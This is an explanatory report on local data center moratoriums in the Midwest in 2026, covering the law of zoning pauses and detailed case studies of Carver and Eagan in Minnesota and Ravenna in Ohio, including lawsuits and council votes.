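# Data center moratoriums in six Midwestern communities, April 2026

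## What a data center moratorium is and why towns were adopting them

A data center moratorium is a temporary halt on new data centers in one city, township or county. While it lasts, the local government does not accept or approve applications to build them, usually because it wants time to write rules for a kind of building its laws do not cover. In April 2026, six local governments in Illinois, Minnesota, Ohio and Michigan adopted, advanced or debated such a halt. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of the law and practice, counts 222 moratoriums on data centers, energy projects and battery storage in 30 states by the end of that month, including some that were only proposals. About 207 covered data centers, and 130 of the 222 dated from the first four months of 2026.

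### From the server closet to the hyperscale campus

A data center is a room or building that houses computers for storing and processing data, and the network, power and cooling equipment they need. One that serves a small business can fit in a closet, according to *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (Graham Sustainability Institute, 2026), a University of Michigan guide. WKAR (2025), the public broadcaster in East Lansing, Michigan, counted five data centers already running in its area, two of them for about 20 years, and suspected that many residents didn't know about them.

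A hyperscale data center is a very large one, often a campus of several buildings, that serves a big cloud or AI company. Definitions vary: the Graham Sustainability Institute sets the minimum at 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, which is smaller than most supermarkets, while Bommarito means sites of several hundred acres that need 100 megawatts (MW) of power or more, measured as the most a data center can draw at one time. Project Flex, a campus planned for Lyon Township in southeastern Michigan, would put at least six buildings with 1.8 million square feet of floor space on 172 acres, according to The Gander's *How many AI data centers are planned in Michigan*.

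Bommarito read 348 moratorium texts closely, including some on energy projects, and found that 59 percent did not define the use they were halting. Without a definition, a pause meant for a hyperscale campus could also cover a bank's server room. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan, in *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026), advises against halting all data centers, because a measure that broad may not survive a lawsuit and would turn away small, harmless projects.

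Cloud computing had been making data centers bigger for years before generative AI made some of them enormous. Quello Center's *Data Centers in Michigan* (2026) estimates that hyperscale centers typically need 10 to 40 times the computing power of data centers from before 2015. Developers look for a large tract near a high-capacity transmission line and a fast fiber-optic cable, with a water source if they plan to cool with water. They also favor places with tax breaks.

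Much of the rural Midwest fits that description. Michigan's attractions include a cool climate, plentiful fresh water and a recent sales tax exemption, Michigan Public reported in *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* (2026). Michael Homier, a lawyer who advises the state's municipalities, told the station that affordable farmland draws companies to the countryside. The Citizens Research Council attributes companies' interest mainly to the tax exemption, which the state adopted in December 2024. A year later, according to Bommarito, observers had identified at least 16 potential sites in ten Michigan counties. A Pew Research Center analysis cited by WCMU (2026), another Michigan public station, projects 64 percent more data center development across the Midwest, most of it in rural areas.

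### How zoning decides a project's fate

Residents who were worried about water, electric bills, noise or farmland went to their city councils and township boards, which control only some of these issues. In Michigan, for instance, state agencies set electric rates and approve large water withdrawals. A local government's main power is over land use, which it regulates through a zoning ordinance, a local law that divides land into districts and sets which uses each district allows and under what conditions.

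How much say officials have over a data center depends on how the ordinance classifies it. Where data centers are a permitted use, a developer can build "by right," which means officials check the plans against written standards and have little discretion to refuse plans that comply. Where they are a special or conditional use (the name varies by state), the planning commission or the elected board reviews each proposal and can attach conditions to its approval. *Local Interventions*, an advocacy toolkit from the AI Now Institute, ranks a conditional use process for data centers as the most important rule a town can adopt. The Citizens Research Council, which is much more favorable to the industry, also thinks special use may be the best category for hyperscale centers.

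If the district does not allow data centers, the developer can ask for a rezoning, which moves a piece of land into a different zoning category. In Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, a developer asked to rezone 575 acres of farmland to build a campus for Oracle and OpenAI. The township had no ordinance on data centers, and the Michigan Townships Association uses the case as a warning to its members in *Data Center Zoning Consideration* (2026). The dispute went to court and ended in a settlement that allows the campus but limits its noise, water use and later expansion.

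A text amendment changes the wording of the ordinance, so it applies to every later applicant. The draft *High Demand Facilities Zoning Ordinance Language* (April 2026) would limit large data centers to the industrial district and allow small ones in the business district as well. A server room that only supports a property's main use would fall under a separate category with looser rules.

Many zoning ordinances didn't mention data centers, so officials had to classify them under an existing use. Aurora, Illinois, treated data centers as warehouses for years, so staff approved them by right, without a public hearing, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026). Sterling Heights, a Detroit suburb, was still using a 1978 zoning code when it paused data centers in February 2026, according to *Michigan Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of that state's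 pauses. A moratorium keeps developers from filing under the old rules while the town writes new ones.

### How a pause works, from vote to expiry

The elected body that makes local law, such as a city council or a township or county board, adopts a moratorium by vote. In most states a simple majority is enough. The body normally gives public notice and holds a hearing before the vote, and some boards must take up an ordinance at two separate meetings, called the first and second readings, before passing it.

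The legal basis for a moratorium varies by state. A Minnesota statute lets a city pass an interim ordinance, a temporary local law that protects a planning study. Michigan, Ohio and Illinois have no such general statute, so local governments there rely on their broader zoning and self-government powers. Bommarito warns that a council that skips the zoning procedures and invokes only its general power to protect health and safety may lose in court if a judge decides that the measure actually regulates land use. Courts in several states have also held that a council can suspend an ordinance only by passing another ordinance, not by a resolution, which is a less formal act. Michigan State University's advisers to local governments therefore warn against using resolutions, but Saginaw, Pontiac and Sterling Heights used them.

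Once the pause takes effect, officials stop accepting or approving applications. Existing data centers keep running, and approved projects generally go ahead. Lyon Township passed a 180-day moratorium in May 2026, too late to affect Project Flex, which it had already approved. Pending applications are harder to handle. Bommarito advises exempting any that were substantially complete, since a developer who spent money relying on the old rules may have a claim for compensation. Yet 77 percent of the texts he analyzed had no exemptions. A pause also applies only within the municipality that adopts it. The village of Romeo, Michigan, adopted one in January 2026 because of a 312-acre proposal in neighboring Washington Township, where Romeo has no authority.

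Most pauses run for six months or a year, but Manitowoc County, Wisconsin, chose 18 months in April 2026, and Huron County, Michigan, chose three years in May. Longer pauses carry more legal risk. In a 2002 case about building near Lake Tahoe, the US Supreme Court held that 32 months of moratoriums did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but it advised special skepticism toward any moratorium longer than a year. Michigan law is less clear. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who works with municipalities on these measures, told Michigan Public that pauses of six months to a year are generally defensible in court. Bommarito found no Michigan appellate decision that upheld one longer than six months, so a Michigan township that chooses a year is relying more on its lawyers' judgment than on precedent.

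A town is supposed to use the moratorium to prepare rules for data centers. Patterson says officials review the master plan, which sets long-range goals for land use, and consider where a data center could fit. They commission studies of water, electric capacity and noise, then draft zoning text that assigns data centers of different sizes to particular districts and sets standards for them. Courts look for evidence of this work. Minnesota's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a moratorium is valid only if the local government acts in good faith, limits its length and proceeds promptly with the study.

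A pause ends when its term runs out, or earlier if new rules take effect, though the board can extend it. The new rules can later be repealed, as they were in Mason, a small city south of Lansing. Mason set a 90-day pause in January 2026 and lifted it within five weeks, after the council passed a data center ordinance (WKAR, 2026) by a 5-2 vote. Residents then gathered enough signatures to suspend the ordinance, and the council repealed it, so at the end of April Mason had neither a pause nor data center rules.

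Some developers drop their projects during a moratorium. Howell Township, Michigan, passed a six-month moratorium in November 2025 while a developer was seeking rezoning for a billion-dollar campus linked to Meta, and the developer withdrew the request the next month. The Citizens Research Council thinks the moratorium deterred the developer, since many developers care most about speed. It understands why officials facing angry residents might want to extend a pause indefinitely, but cautions that they may come to regret the lost tax revenue.

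### Why a pause is not a ban

Bommarito defines a moratorium as a temporary halt that accompanies active planning and responds to concerns the government has identified. A moratorium that a town renews indefinitely is therefore no longer a moratorium in law. A permanent prohibition has to go through the full process for changing a zoning ordinance. Michigan law also bars local zoning from totally prohibiting a land use where there is a "demonstrated need" for it in the community or the surrounding area.

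Michigan officials often take this to mean that they cannot ban data centers, and the Michigan Townships Association lists complete bans among prohibited actions. The Citizens Research Council is less certain. A developer would have to prove the need for a data center, which could be difficult when servers hundreds of miles away can do the same job. No court has decided the question.

The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had tried to halt data centers and only three that had banned them permanently, according to *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (Route Fifty, August 2026). One of the three, Marshall County, Indiana, had started with a two-year pause in February 2025.

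### How common pauses were

Nobody has a complete count of data center moratoriums, and the partial counts disagree. The U.S. Data Center Moratorium Tracker listed 69 jurisdictions with active pauses in April 2026, according to Deseret News (2026). That is a third of Bommarito's figure for the same month, partly because he included proposed and expired measures. He counted 35 in Ohio, 34 in Michigan, five in Illinois and four in Minnesota. By August, the National League of Cities had found at least ten places in Illinois where officials had proposed a pause or gone further.

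Michigan has the best data. WKAR (2026) reported that journalists there had counted at least 27 communities with pauses in late February. Michigan Public counted at least 52 by June 29. A survey of local governments produced a much larger number. The Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy (CLOSUP) at the University of Michigan polled counties, townships, cities and villages across the state from March 30 to June 9 for its *Spring 2026 Michigan Public Policy Survey* (2026), and 72 percent responded. Of those that answered the question on moratoriums, 39 percent had one on large-scale data centers and another 33 percent were considering one.

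That 39 percent excludes Michigan local governments that do not plan or zone. CLOSUP, which puts them at 14 percent, told them to skip the question. Including them lowers the share with a moratorium to roughly a third. A third of the state's more than 1,800 local governments would be several hundred, but journalists had found only 52. Reporters surely miss votes in small townships, and some officials may have counted a draft moratorium or a neighbor's. Those guesses hardly seem enough to explain the gap, so the survey is better evidence that moratoriums were widespread than of their exact number.

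In the CLOSUP survey, moratoriums were more common in places that called themselves urban (74 percent) than in rural ones (32 percent), even though developers may prefer farmland. The share ranged from 64 percent in the southeast of the state to 11 percent in the northern Lower Peninsula. Only 7 percent of governments said a developer had approached them about a large data center, and only 5 percent said they already had an ordinance on the subject, so most of these pauses came before any project did. Meridian Township, next to Lansing, adopted a moratorium in May when it had no data center proposal. Its supervisor, Scott Hendrickson, called it "pushing the pause button", as WKAR reported in *Meridian Township is officially putting a pause on any data centers* (2026).

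Route Fifty reported in August that several localities would instead hold public votes later in 2026 on whether to allow data centers, or on the zoning requirements or tax breaks that go with them.

In April 2026 the six Midwestern governments were at these points:

- Carver, Minnesota: the city took up a one-year pause, with no project proposed.
- Ravenna, Ohio: city council members considered a halt on data centers.
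- Champaign County, Illinois: the county board weighed a pause of nine months against one of twelve.
- Lowell Township, Michigan: the township board held the first reading of a six-month moratorium and set the second for May 18.
- Lansing, Michigan: the city considered a pause on new data centers.
- Minneapolis, Minnesota: the city council debated an interim ordinance.

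## Carver, Minnesota: a one-year pause with no project proposed

On April 6, 2026, the city council of Carver, Minnesota, voted unanimously to halt data center construction for up to a year. Carver is a small city on the Minnesota River, southwest of Minneapolis. The moratorium does not apply to the rest of Carver County. No company had proposed a data center in the city. Erin Smith, the city's community development director, told the council that no parcel within the city limits was large enough for one, according to *Carver Adopts Data Center Moratorium*, a report by the volunteer-run Carver County Local News. She must have meant a large data center.

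### What the council adopted

The pause is Interim Ordinance 01-2026. *Minnesota Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of the state's pauses, lists the city's reasons: its zoning code did not specifically regulate data centers, AI and cloud computing were growing fast, and the effects on public utilities and the environment were uncertain. City staff, consultants and the Planning Commission are to study the subject and recommend rules to the council. The year began when the ordinance took effect, not when it was passed, so the pause lasts until at least April 6, 2027, unless the council repeals it or adopts data center zoning sooner.

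According to FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers*, the council wanted staff to examine how data centers affect the "natural and built environment" and to recommend rules on water systems and sound. Mayor Johnson had described a similar study before the vote in her column *Carver to Consider Data Center Moratorium* (2026). She listed zoning, water availability and noise, and wrote that a year would give Carver time to learn from other cities. She compared the situation to 2023, when Minnesota legalized recreational cannabis and Carver paused cannabis businesses, which were also new to the city.

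News coverage of the vote mentions no minimum size or power draw, so the pause appears to cover every new data center in the city.

### Why a city with no applicant acted

Smith was thinking about land just outside Carver. The city may eventually annex properties along its border, and some of them could hold a data center. Until then, it has little control over their use. According to the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Planning, Zoning*, state law lets a city zone land up to two miles beyond its limits only where the county or township has no zoning of its own. After annexation, the land would come under Carver's code, and Smith warned that a data center could be allowed there because the code doesn't mention them.

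She also thought developers had good reasons to look at Minnesota. Its cool climate reduces the need for cooling, and the state offers land, groundwater, utilities and tax incentives. She told the council that opponents worry about water use and generator noise, while supporters point to jobs and tax revenue.

Carver had no urgent need for the pause, but acting early had little downside. The city turned nobody away, and staff could write rules without a particular company's plans in front of them. However, the year may run out before any of the border land becomes part of the city, in which case only permanent rules would protect Carver.

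Council member Kristy Conrade asked whether those rules could be a ban. City attorney Dave Anderson said they possibly could, but that an ordinance can't be "arbitrary and capricious" and Carver could not prohibit data centers while allowing very similar industrial uses. This fits the state's zoning law, which requires the same rules for each kind of use throughout a district. A ban would therefore need evidence that data centers differ from the factories and warehouses in the same district, and the city would have to find that evidence in its study. Anderson also warned that a very large company might sue to make an example of a city that turned it down.

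### What Minnesota law allows

Carver's authority for the pause comes from section 462.355, subdivision 4, of Minnesota's statutes (Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, *Adopt, Amend Comprehensive Plan; Interim Ordinance*). A council may adopt an interim ordinance if the city is conducting a study, has authorized one, or has held or scheduled a hearing on changing its zoning or its comprehensive plan, the long-range plan for how the city will grow. It may also adopt one after the city annexes land that has no plans or controls yet. Its purpose must be to protect the planning process and the health, safety and welfare of residents. The ordinance can restrict or prohibit any use of land, in all or part of the city, for up to one year from its effective date.

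Cities usually write these conditions into the ordinance. *Interim Ordinance Data Centers*, from Elko New Market, another small Minnesota city, cites the subdivision by number, lists possible effects on neighbors (electricity and water use, light, noise) and declares an immediate need to study them.

Carver met the test by ordering a study. It could have waited to adopt a pause until it annexed land, but a developer might have filed an application first, and the statute limits what a city can do about projects already under way. An interim ordinance cannot stop a subdivision that already has preliminary approval. It also does not extend the state deadline, generally 60 days, for deciding on an application filed before the pause took effect.

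A council can pass an interim ordinance quickly because the statute requires a public hearing beforehand only when the pause affects livestock or housing. Ordinary zoning needs a hearing with ten days' published notice, and landowners named Duncanson sued Danville, arguing that an interim ordinance does too. In 1996, the Minnesota Court of Appeals agreed with Danville that its measure was an interim ordinance and that the zoning rule didn't apply.

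Extending a pause is much harder. The council must hold a hearing 15 to 30 days before the pause expires, adopt written findings, and show that one of these conditions applies:

- A federal, state or metropolitan agency has not finished a review that the law requires. The pause can then run up to 120 days past the agency's decision.
- Some other process required by state statute, federal law or a court order is incomplete. The limit is again 120 days after it ends.
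- The city had no comprehensive plan when it adopted the pause. It can then have up to one more year.

A special rule also applies to land near municipal airports. A city can't get an extension just because its staff need more time. Carver is in the Twin Cities metropolitan area, where the law requires every city to review and update a comprehensive plan, so it probably can't use the last condition on the list. Its best chance of an extension would be if a metropolitan agency had not finished a required review of a change to the city's comprehensive plan. Otherwise the council has only one year, which gives it considerably less freedom than a Michigan township has.

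### Eagan's thresholds

Carver followed Eagan, a suburb south of St. Paul that passed Minnesota's first data center moratorium on February 17, 2026. Eagan's council also voted unanimously, after a public hearing. Colvin reported in *Eagan places 1-year pause on new data center developments* that residents brought up energy and water use. Mayor Mike Maguire wanted to know how a large data center in Minnesota would differ from one in Virginia or Georgia.

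Eagan's pause covers any data center or cryptocurrency mining operation that would either use more than 20 MW of electricity or stand within 500 feet of residential land, according to the City of Eagan and FOX 9's *Minnesota's first-ever ban on data center, crypto operations approved*. Some coverage has described the pause as applying to projects that meet both conditions, which would be far narrower. Under the actual terms, a developer could still propose a 15 MW center well away from houses, but not a 5 MW center across the street from them.

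During the pause, the city issues no building permits for covered projects, except for necessary repairs. Owners of existing or approved data centers can make improvements only if these do not allow power use above 9 MW, according to *Minnesota Moratoria*, which used a draft of the ordinance. That limit is less than half the threshold for a new center.

The thresholds reflect the data centers Eagan already had. The city listed four that it had approved before the moratorium. Two of them, a 12 MW facility in a former Thomson Reuters building and a new 5 MW building, were not yet open in February. Maguire said the size and scope of the new generation of data centers made the council hesitate. City staff are studying long-term infrastructure, energy and water use, noise, design standards and where data centers fit in the zoning code. The moratorium ends on February 17, 2027, unless the council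 lifts it earlier.

Other Minnesota governments soon adopted or considered pauses, including Minneapolis, which used the same kind of interim ordinance. Waite Park, near St. Cloud, scheduled a May 4 hearing on a one-year pause. KNSI, a local radio station, reported that the aim was to draft rules before any developer came forward. Leigh Currie of the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, a group that has sued over data centers, blamed the pauses on the lack of a statewide permitting system, which she said left cities to act on their own. She said cities can also review each proposal individually.

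### The Eagan Capital lawsuit

On June 15 a data center owner called Eagan Capital sued Eagan, arguing that the city had no authority to impose the moratorium. The company claims that the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission has "exclusive authority to regulate electricity demand," according to the complaint quoted in MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026). As evidence that Eagan is regulating electricity, the company cites the ordinance's exception for data centers that use less electricity, according to FOX 9's *Eagan data center moratorium*.

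Eagan Capital is seeking $50,000 in damages, a small sum for a data center owner. The figure may be a formality, because under Minnesota's court rules, plaintiffs with larger claims must plead only that they want more than $50,000.

In response, the city says its staff found temporary trailer-mounted chillers running without the required permits. In May the council denied Eagan Capital an interim use permit because the property's existing zoning did not allow the use. The city told MPR News that it would vigorously defend the moratorium. If the city's account of the permit is right, the council would have refused Eagan Capital even without a moratorium, which would make it harder to blame the moratorium for any losses on the chillers.

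The argument about electricity is not obviously strong. The commission sets rates and terms of service for eight major utilities, while Eagan's ordinance uses power draw only to decide which buildings must wait. State law lets a city pause "any use" of land. Still, a 20 MW threshold does limit how much electricity a new customer in Eagan can use, and a judge could see that as regulating demand. The court set a hearing for August 12, but no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

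### Whether the argument reaches Carver

Eagan Capital's argument is much weaker against Carver's pause, which appears to cover all data centers and so has no megawatt threshold to challenge as electricity regulation. A ruling against the city of Eagan on that narrow ground would not affect Carver's ordinance. A broader ruling, that cities cannot pause data centers at all because of the power they use, could affect it, but Carver also based its pause on water, noise and a gap in its zoning code.

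Carver also has no obvious plaintiff. By contrast, the Florida developer QLevr was already seeking approval for a 55,000-square-foot data center in Inver Grove Heights, a suburb next to Eagan, before that city adopted a moratorium. QLevr threatened to sue as early as April 16 and put its potential damages at $150 million, according to West St. Paul Reader's *Proposed Data Center for Inver Grove Heights* (2026). The city's insurance would cover only $1 million. The council approved the one-year moratorium anyway in June, by a 3-2 vote. QLevr sued in July, arguing that it had followed the rules for a permitted use until the city changed them at the last moment.

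City officials estimated that losing the lawsuit could cost at least $20 million. QLevr's lawyers offered to drop it without damages if the city excluded the project from the moratorium, and the council agreed on September 14, according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights exempts data center project from city moratorium* (2026). Council member Tony Scales, who had voted for the moratorium, also voted for the exemption. He thought that if the city kept fighting, residents would pay a lot of money and get the data center anyway. The moratorium still applies to everyone else.

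Nobody in Carver had spent money on an application when the council voted. A landowner could complain about a lost opportunity, but would have to show that a one-year delay caused real harm on land where no one had proposed to build. The litigation risk that Anderson described comes later, if Carver adopts a ban or rejects a project.

### What the study has produced

By early December 2026 Carver had published no findings and no draft rules. That is roughly in line with the modest plan Smith described to the council in April, which was for staff to follow the news, watch how other communities handled data centers, and return with a clearer picture by the spring of 2027. If someone challenged the pause, the city would need to show more than news coverage it had collected, because Minnesota courts expect a local government to proceed promptly with its study.

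Carver has more information to draw on now than it had in April. The City of Minneapolis' *Data centers* (2026) describes a report the city has published on how cities across the country regulate data centers and how the buildings affect taxes, the environment and the power grid. In October, Harrington, Coleman and colleagues (2026) published a toolkit for local officials in *Data Centers, Water, and Energy*, after a year of work with three small cities in southeastern Minnesota. It explains who regulates electricity and water and where a local government can take part. They wrote it for that region but suggest it may be useful elsewhere because there is so little research on data centers.

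The city has less time than Smith's timetable suggests. Permanent zoning rules need a public hearing with ten days' notice and approval by a majority of all council members. If the council starts the process itself, it must also send the draft to the Planning Commission and wait for a recommendation or for 60 days to pass. A draft that reaches the commission after early February 2027 might not become law before the pause ends.

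## Ravenna, Ohio: from a crowded committee meeting to a citywide moratorium

In Ravenna, a small city east of Akron in northeastern Ohio, local landowner Ray Harner wanted to put a data center on his property on State Route 14, across from a hospital, and had talked with city staff about it. On April 20, 2026, two weeks after one of those talks and before Harner had made a formal proposal, the city council halted new data centers for a year.

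### The former General Electric plant

Harner's land holds a former General Electric factory. Part of the site already housed a 500-server Bitcoin mining operation, according to The Portager, a local news site. Bitcoin miners run computers around the clock to earn cryptocurrency. Ravenna's zoning code did not mention data centers, and Carmen Laudato, who chairs the council's planning committee, said this left the city's planning commission with no reason to refuse one.

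The planning commission rules on permit applications, while the planning committee, made up of three council members, prepares legislation. According to Laudato, Harner had said he would ask the commission for a conditional use permit but had not said when. The commission's next meeting was on April 27. Laudato said she learned of the idea only on April 7, when she overheard a conversation in City Hall, as DiAlesandro reported in *Ravenna City Council rushes to block potential data center proposal*.

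The AI Now Institute favors conditional use review, but Laudato called it "irresponsible" to bring in a data center that way before the city had "guardrails". Her objection makes sense for a code with no data center standards, because the commission would have had to invent conditions for its first applicant.

City administrators disagreed about how worried to be. Dennis West, the economic development director, told DiAlesandro that nobody had informed the council because there was no formal proposal, only talk. He expected any data center in Ravenna to be a small one that stored backups for local companies, and he suggested it could bring a few jobs with six-figure pay. He also thought the city had enough water, but city engineer Bob Finney disagreed. Finney had met Harner on April 6 and told him the city would never guarantee a set amount of water for cooling, since pipes break and plants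 shut down. Harner's team said they had another cooling method in mind, but Finney could not say what it was.

FirstEnergy, the electric utility, had given verbal assurances of 22 kilowatts beyond the 10 kilowatts available from Harner's own substation, according to DiAlesandro, and Finney wanted that commitment in writing. These are the only published figures for the project's power supply, and the unit should almost certainly be megawatts. Council member Tyler Marovich told the planning committee that one rack of AI servers can draw up to 70 kilowatts, more than twice the combined 32 kilowatts.

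If the total was 32 MW, the site could have supported a data center well above the 20 MW threshold in Eagan, Minnesota. That would be a lot of electricity for backing up local companies' files. But Harner may not have planned to use all of it, and he declined to comment on his plans.

### The committee meeting of April 10

The planning committee called a special meeting at short notice for 3 p.m. on Friday, April 10. It was standing room only, according to Weekly Villager's eyewitness account, *Ravenna Planning Commission Hosts Meeting on Data Centers*, whose headline mistakenly calls the committee a commission. Ravenna City Council's *Planning Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026) lists about 70 people besides the council and senior staff. Harner was one of them, but the minutes contain no remarks by him.

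Before any resident spoke, all three committee members said they favored a pause. Laudato said the city's new comprehensive plan did not cover data centers and that officials needed time to work out what to ask a developer. Amy Michael had been following a proposed moratorium in nearby Tallmadge and had alerted the committee to it. She worried that higher demand would push Ravenna's water plant into a stricter operating class that requires more staff, and that firefighters would need new equipment and training. Christina West, the third member, wanted more information before making any permanent decision.

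Laudato's daughter Allison, an aerospace engineer, then explained how servers, cooling systems, backup generators and substations work together. She suggested that officials ask developers about later expansion, generator permits and the fuel for any turbines.

None of the residents whose comments appear in the minutes supported a data center. Denise Brostowitz said she had found few projects that their host communities liked, and that those few involved extensive legal agreements and public disclosure. Donald Rankin, an organist, warned that sound too low to hear could affect people up to a mile away. Miriam Frydrak asked what residents would get in return for higher utility bills. Leo Diamantis, from the nearby city of Aurora, blamed data centers for rising prices in the auctions that grid operators hold to secure enough generating capacity.

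Several speakers came from outside the city. Frank Hairston, who lives near Harner's property, spoke for neighborhoods that get their water from Ravenna's system. Sue Tuttle said that trustees in Shalersville Township, which had its own proposal to deal with, would share whatever they learned. The attendance list also includes two trustees of Ravenna Township, which has a separate government from the city. Their board adopted its own pause four days later.

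Council President Rob Kairis was careful to describe the measure as citywide planning and not a response to one proposal. But council member Paul Moskun passed on homeowners' worries about "the proposed project", and Laudato told DiAlesandro that the city needed "a hard stop" before Harner or anyone else could get a permit. Courts prefer Kairis's description, but both are true, because Harner's inquiry prompted the pause and the gap in the code would have remained for the next applicant.

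One resident asked why the city couldn't simply prohibit data centers. Laudato replied that the council could legislate faster than citizens could through an initiative, which did not answer the question. She addressed it three days later, saying that a moratorium is easier to defend in court than a ban, according to Ravenna City Council's minutes for April 13.

The committee voted unanimously to send the idea to the Committee of the Whole, where the full council discusses measures before voting on them. The smaller committee had no power to do more. Five days later, a radio report, Maczko's *Data center ban* (2026), said the committee had voted to ban data centers for 12 months, but Ravenna had neither a ban nor a moratorium at that point.

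### Will Hollingsworth's speech

Will Hollingsworth, a library employee and former programmer, gave the speech that made Ravenna briefly famous. *Inside One Ravenna Resident's Fight Against Data Centers* (Nickoloff, 2026) reports that Hollingsworth had trained an AI program that took over their job at a mattress company. They told the committee that they were not cynical about technology, but that clean water for a Ravenna child was "worth more than a billion AI-generated images".

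In the speech, Hollingsworth described data centers as resource extraction, in which technology companies take the profit while towns supply the water and electricity. Hollingsworth argued that towns get few permanent jobs in return, and urged officials to be skeptical of industry-funded environmental studies.

Hollingsworth also questioned closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water. Developers often present it as the solution to water use. Hollingsworth compared it to a car's transmission, whose fluid also stays in a closed system but sometimes needs flushing and can leak, according to Weekly Villager.

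Nickoloff reported in May that the speech had drawn more than 600,000 views on Hollingsworth's TikTok channel and that a copy on X had drawn more than 360,000. Futurism and Yahoo also covered it. Hollingsworth hoped to go on a speaking tour of northeastern Ohio, but added, "My end goal is not to become a podcast grifter." Hollingsworth called data centers one of the first truly bipartisan issues in a decade.

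The speech probably had little effect on the outcome in Ravenna, since the whole committee had already backed a pause. It had more influence elsewhere. Hollingsworth spoke to the city council in Twinsburg, north of Ravenna, before it voted for a moratorium.

### What the council passed on April 20

The Committee of the Whole took up the moratorium at 6 p.m. on April 20 and sent it forward without opposition. According to Ravenna City Council's *Committee of the Whole Meeting Minutes* (2026), the moratorium bars the city from approving zoning permits, conditional use permits, variances, site plans or building permits for new data centers. The Planning Commission is to study data centers' effects on utilities and how the zoning code should classify them. The moratorium lasts one year, but the council can end it early if it adopts new rules, or extend it if the study needs more time.

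Laudato said the definition was deliberately broad so that nobody could get around the pause by calling a project something else. It covers server farms, cloud computing facilities, colocation centers (where several companies rent space for their servers), cryptocurrency mines and other high-density computing. So the small backup centers Dennis West had in mind must also wait, which is the side effect the Citizens Research Council of Michigan warns about.

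The council then held a special meeting to vote on Ordinance 2026-067. Ravenna City Council's *Special Meeting Minutes* (2026) record "All Ayes" on each of the motions to skip the usual three readings, adopt the emergency clause and pass the ordinance, but give no tally. Eight members were present, including Kairis, but the roll calls on other measures that night list only the other seven, so the vote was most likely 7-0.

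The time of the vote is also a little uncertain. According to the minutes, the special meeting began at 8:40 p.m. and ended at 8:26 p.m. The starting time must be wrong, because the Committee of the Whole adjourned at 6:42 and the council was in a private session by 7:01. The moratorium and two unrelated ordinances passed in the 19 minutes between.

Much of the short debate was about Bitcoin mining. Laudato was disappointed to learn that a mining operation had opened in the city without the council's review. Michael explained that it had been too small to need the Planning Commission's approval and had not needed city utilities. Laudato said the pause would give the city time to change its code so that future mines would need review.

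That exchange points to a gap in the moratorium. Because the moratorium works by withholding approvals, it may not stop another operation small enough not to need approval. The existing mine can keep running.

The minutes record Laudato criticizing data centers and crypto mines as burdens on the community's resources, but her actual words for data centers were "locusts and leeches on our resources", according to Development Docket's *Ravenna Passes Unanimous Data-Center Moratorium* (2026), which summarizes a report in the local Record-Courier. A developer's lawyer could use that remark to argue that she had made up her mind before the study began.

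### What the emergency clause did

Under Ohio's general law for cities, most ordinances take effect after 30 days, which gives opponents time to petition for a referendum. An emergency ordinance takes effect at once, and voters cannot force a referendum on it. To pass one, the council must explain why the matter is urgent, and two-thirds of its members must agree. Cities with their own charters, such as Ravenna, can vary these rules. Michael told residents that the moratorium would need at least five votes, which is just over two-thirds of seven.

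Ravenna's council attaches the emergency clause to almost everything. In July it declared one emergency to buy Tasers and another to accept donations for a community picnic. The clause's usual wording is solemn. The neighboring City of Kent's *Ordinance No. 2026-31* (2026) declares its moratorium necessary for "the immediate preservation of the public peace, health, safety, and welfare".

Ohio councils usually read a measure at three meetings so that everyone has time to review it, but they sometimes suspend the second and third readings, as council member Robin Zambrini explained in The Vindicator's *Hubbard passes data center moratorium* (2026). Hubbard, another city in northeastern Ohio, also passed a 12-month pause with an emergency clause.

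The clause mattered for the data center ordinance because without it, an ordinance passed on April 20 would not have taken effect until late May, even with the extra readings waived. Harner could have applied for his permit in the meantime, and the Planning Commission was due to meet on April 27.

The council adopted the moratorium ten days after the committee first discussed it, and acting this fast carries some legal risk. Kairis told residents in August that Ohio law and the city's code require a public hearing with at least 30 days' notice before a rezoning, according to Ravenna City Council's *Regular Meeting Minutes* (2026). If a court treated the moratorium as a zoning measure, as Bommarito warns it might, a challenger could argue that Ravenna should have given the same notice.

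A recent ruling makes such a challenge less likely to succeed. In October 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously sided with Lordstown, a village east of Ravenna that had refused to consider a data center's site plan after adopting a moratorium (Marietta Times, *Village with data center moratorium won't have to consider site plan*, 2026). Ravenna appears to be in a stronger position than Lordstown was, since Harner had submitted no plan when the council acted. The ruling does not necessarily excuse every procedural shortcut, and it concerned a pause, not the permanent rules that Ravenna still has to write.

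### Neighboring pauses and their dates

Several of Ravenna's neighbors acted in the same two weeks, and accounts of when they did so conflict.

- Kent passed a moratorium of up to one year on April 15, according to the City of Kent's signed ordinance. Ravenna's minutes have Laudato saying on April 10 that Kent had "recently adopted" one. She may have been referring to an earlier step in Kent's process, but the signed ordinance is better evidence of the date.
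- Ravenna Township (2026) adopted a six-month pause on April 14 by a 3-0 vote. Its zoning commission had scheduled a hearing on the pros and cons of data centers for March 4, before Laudato had heard of Harner's idea, according to NoticeRegistry's *Ravenna Township Zoning Commission Board Public Meeting Notification* (2026).
- Shalersville Township already had a moratorium. Its trustees extended it by six months a few days before Ravenna's committee met, Maczko reported.
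- Tallmadge passed a six-month moratorium on April 13, according to Development Docket. But on the morning of April 15, Maczko reported that the city was still considering one and would hold a public hearing that night. A local reporter announcing a hearing for the same evening is more likely to be right, so the April 13 date is probably wrong.

Development Docket describes these governments as part of a six-member bloc and calls it the most coordinated regional resistance in Ohio. They certainly watched one another. Michael got the idea from Tallmadge, and activists from a countywide group, Portage Residents for Responsible Development, went from meeting to meeting. But the measures differ in length and wording, as they would if each government had written its own. For example, the title of Kent's measure refers to "AI data centers", but its definition covers almost any building that houses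 networked computers for storing or processing data.

The township's pause mattered most to Ravenna. Michael had warned that developers might be interested in land the township owned, and the city's moratorium applies only within the city limits. The township's pause was set for only six months, so without an extension it would have ended in mid-October, six months before the city's.

### The proposed statewide limit of 25 MW

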